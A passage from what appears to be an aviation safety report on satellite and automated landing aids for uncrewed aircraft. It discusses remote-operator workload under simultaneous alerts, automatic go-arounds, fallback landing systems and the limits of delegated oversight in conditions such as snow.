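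Alerting a remote operator may not be enough if the landing aid is used on an uncrewed aircraft whose autopilot follows its guidance. Suppose one operator supervises ten aircraft and fog spreads along a coast while five of them are on approach. If each alert takes 25 seconds to handle, the fifth aircraft waits 100 seconds, almost the whole time it needs to fly from 5 km to 0.3 km. The aircraft therefore has to go around automatically and inform the operator afterwards. In its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations, and it would not be realistic here to expect one operator to handle all five alerts in time.

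A go-around solves the problem only temporarily, because the aircraft still has to land. A pilot can fly to another airfield and land by eye. An uncrewed aircraft needs either enough fuel to reach an airfield where conditions are inside both domains, or a second landing system that works where the first does not. This fallback has to complete the flight, so it may need a higher assurance level than the satellite guidance on the crewed aeroplane.

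Delegated oversight has the same limits as the monitors described earlier. An oversight system that was not designed to account for snow may let an approach continue to a runway with snow on it, whereas a pilot who sees the snow can disregard the guidance even if no alarm has sounded.
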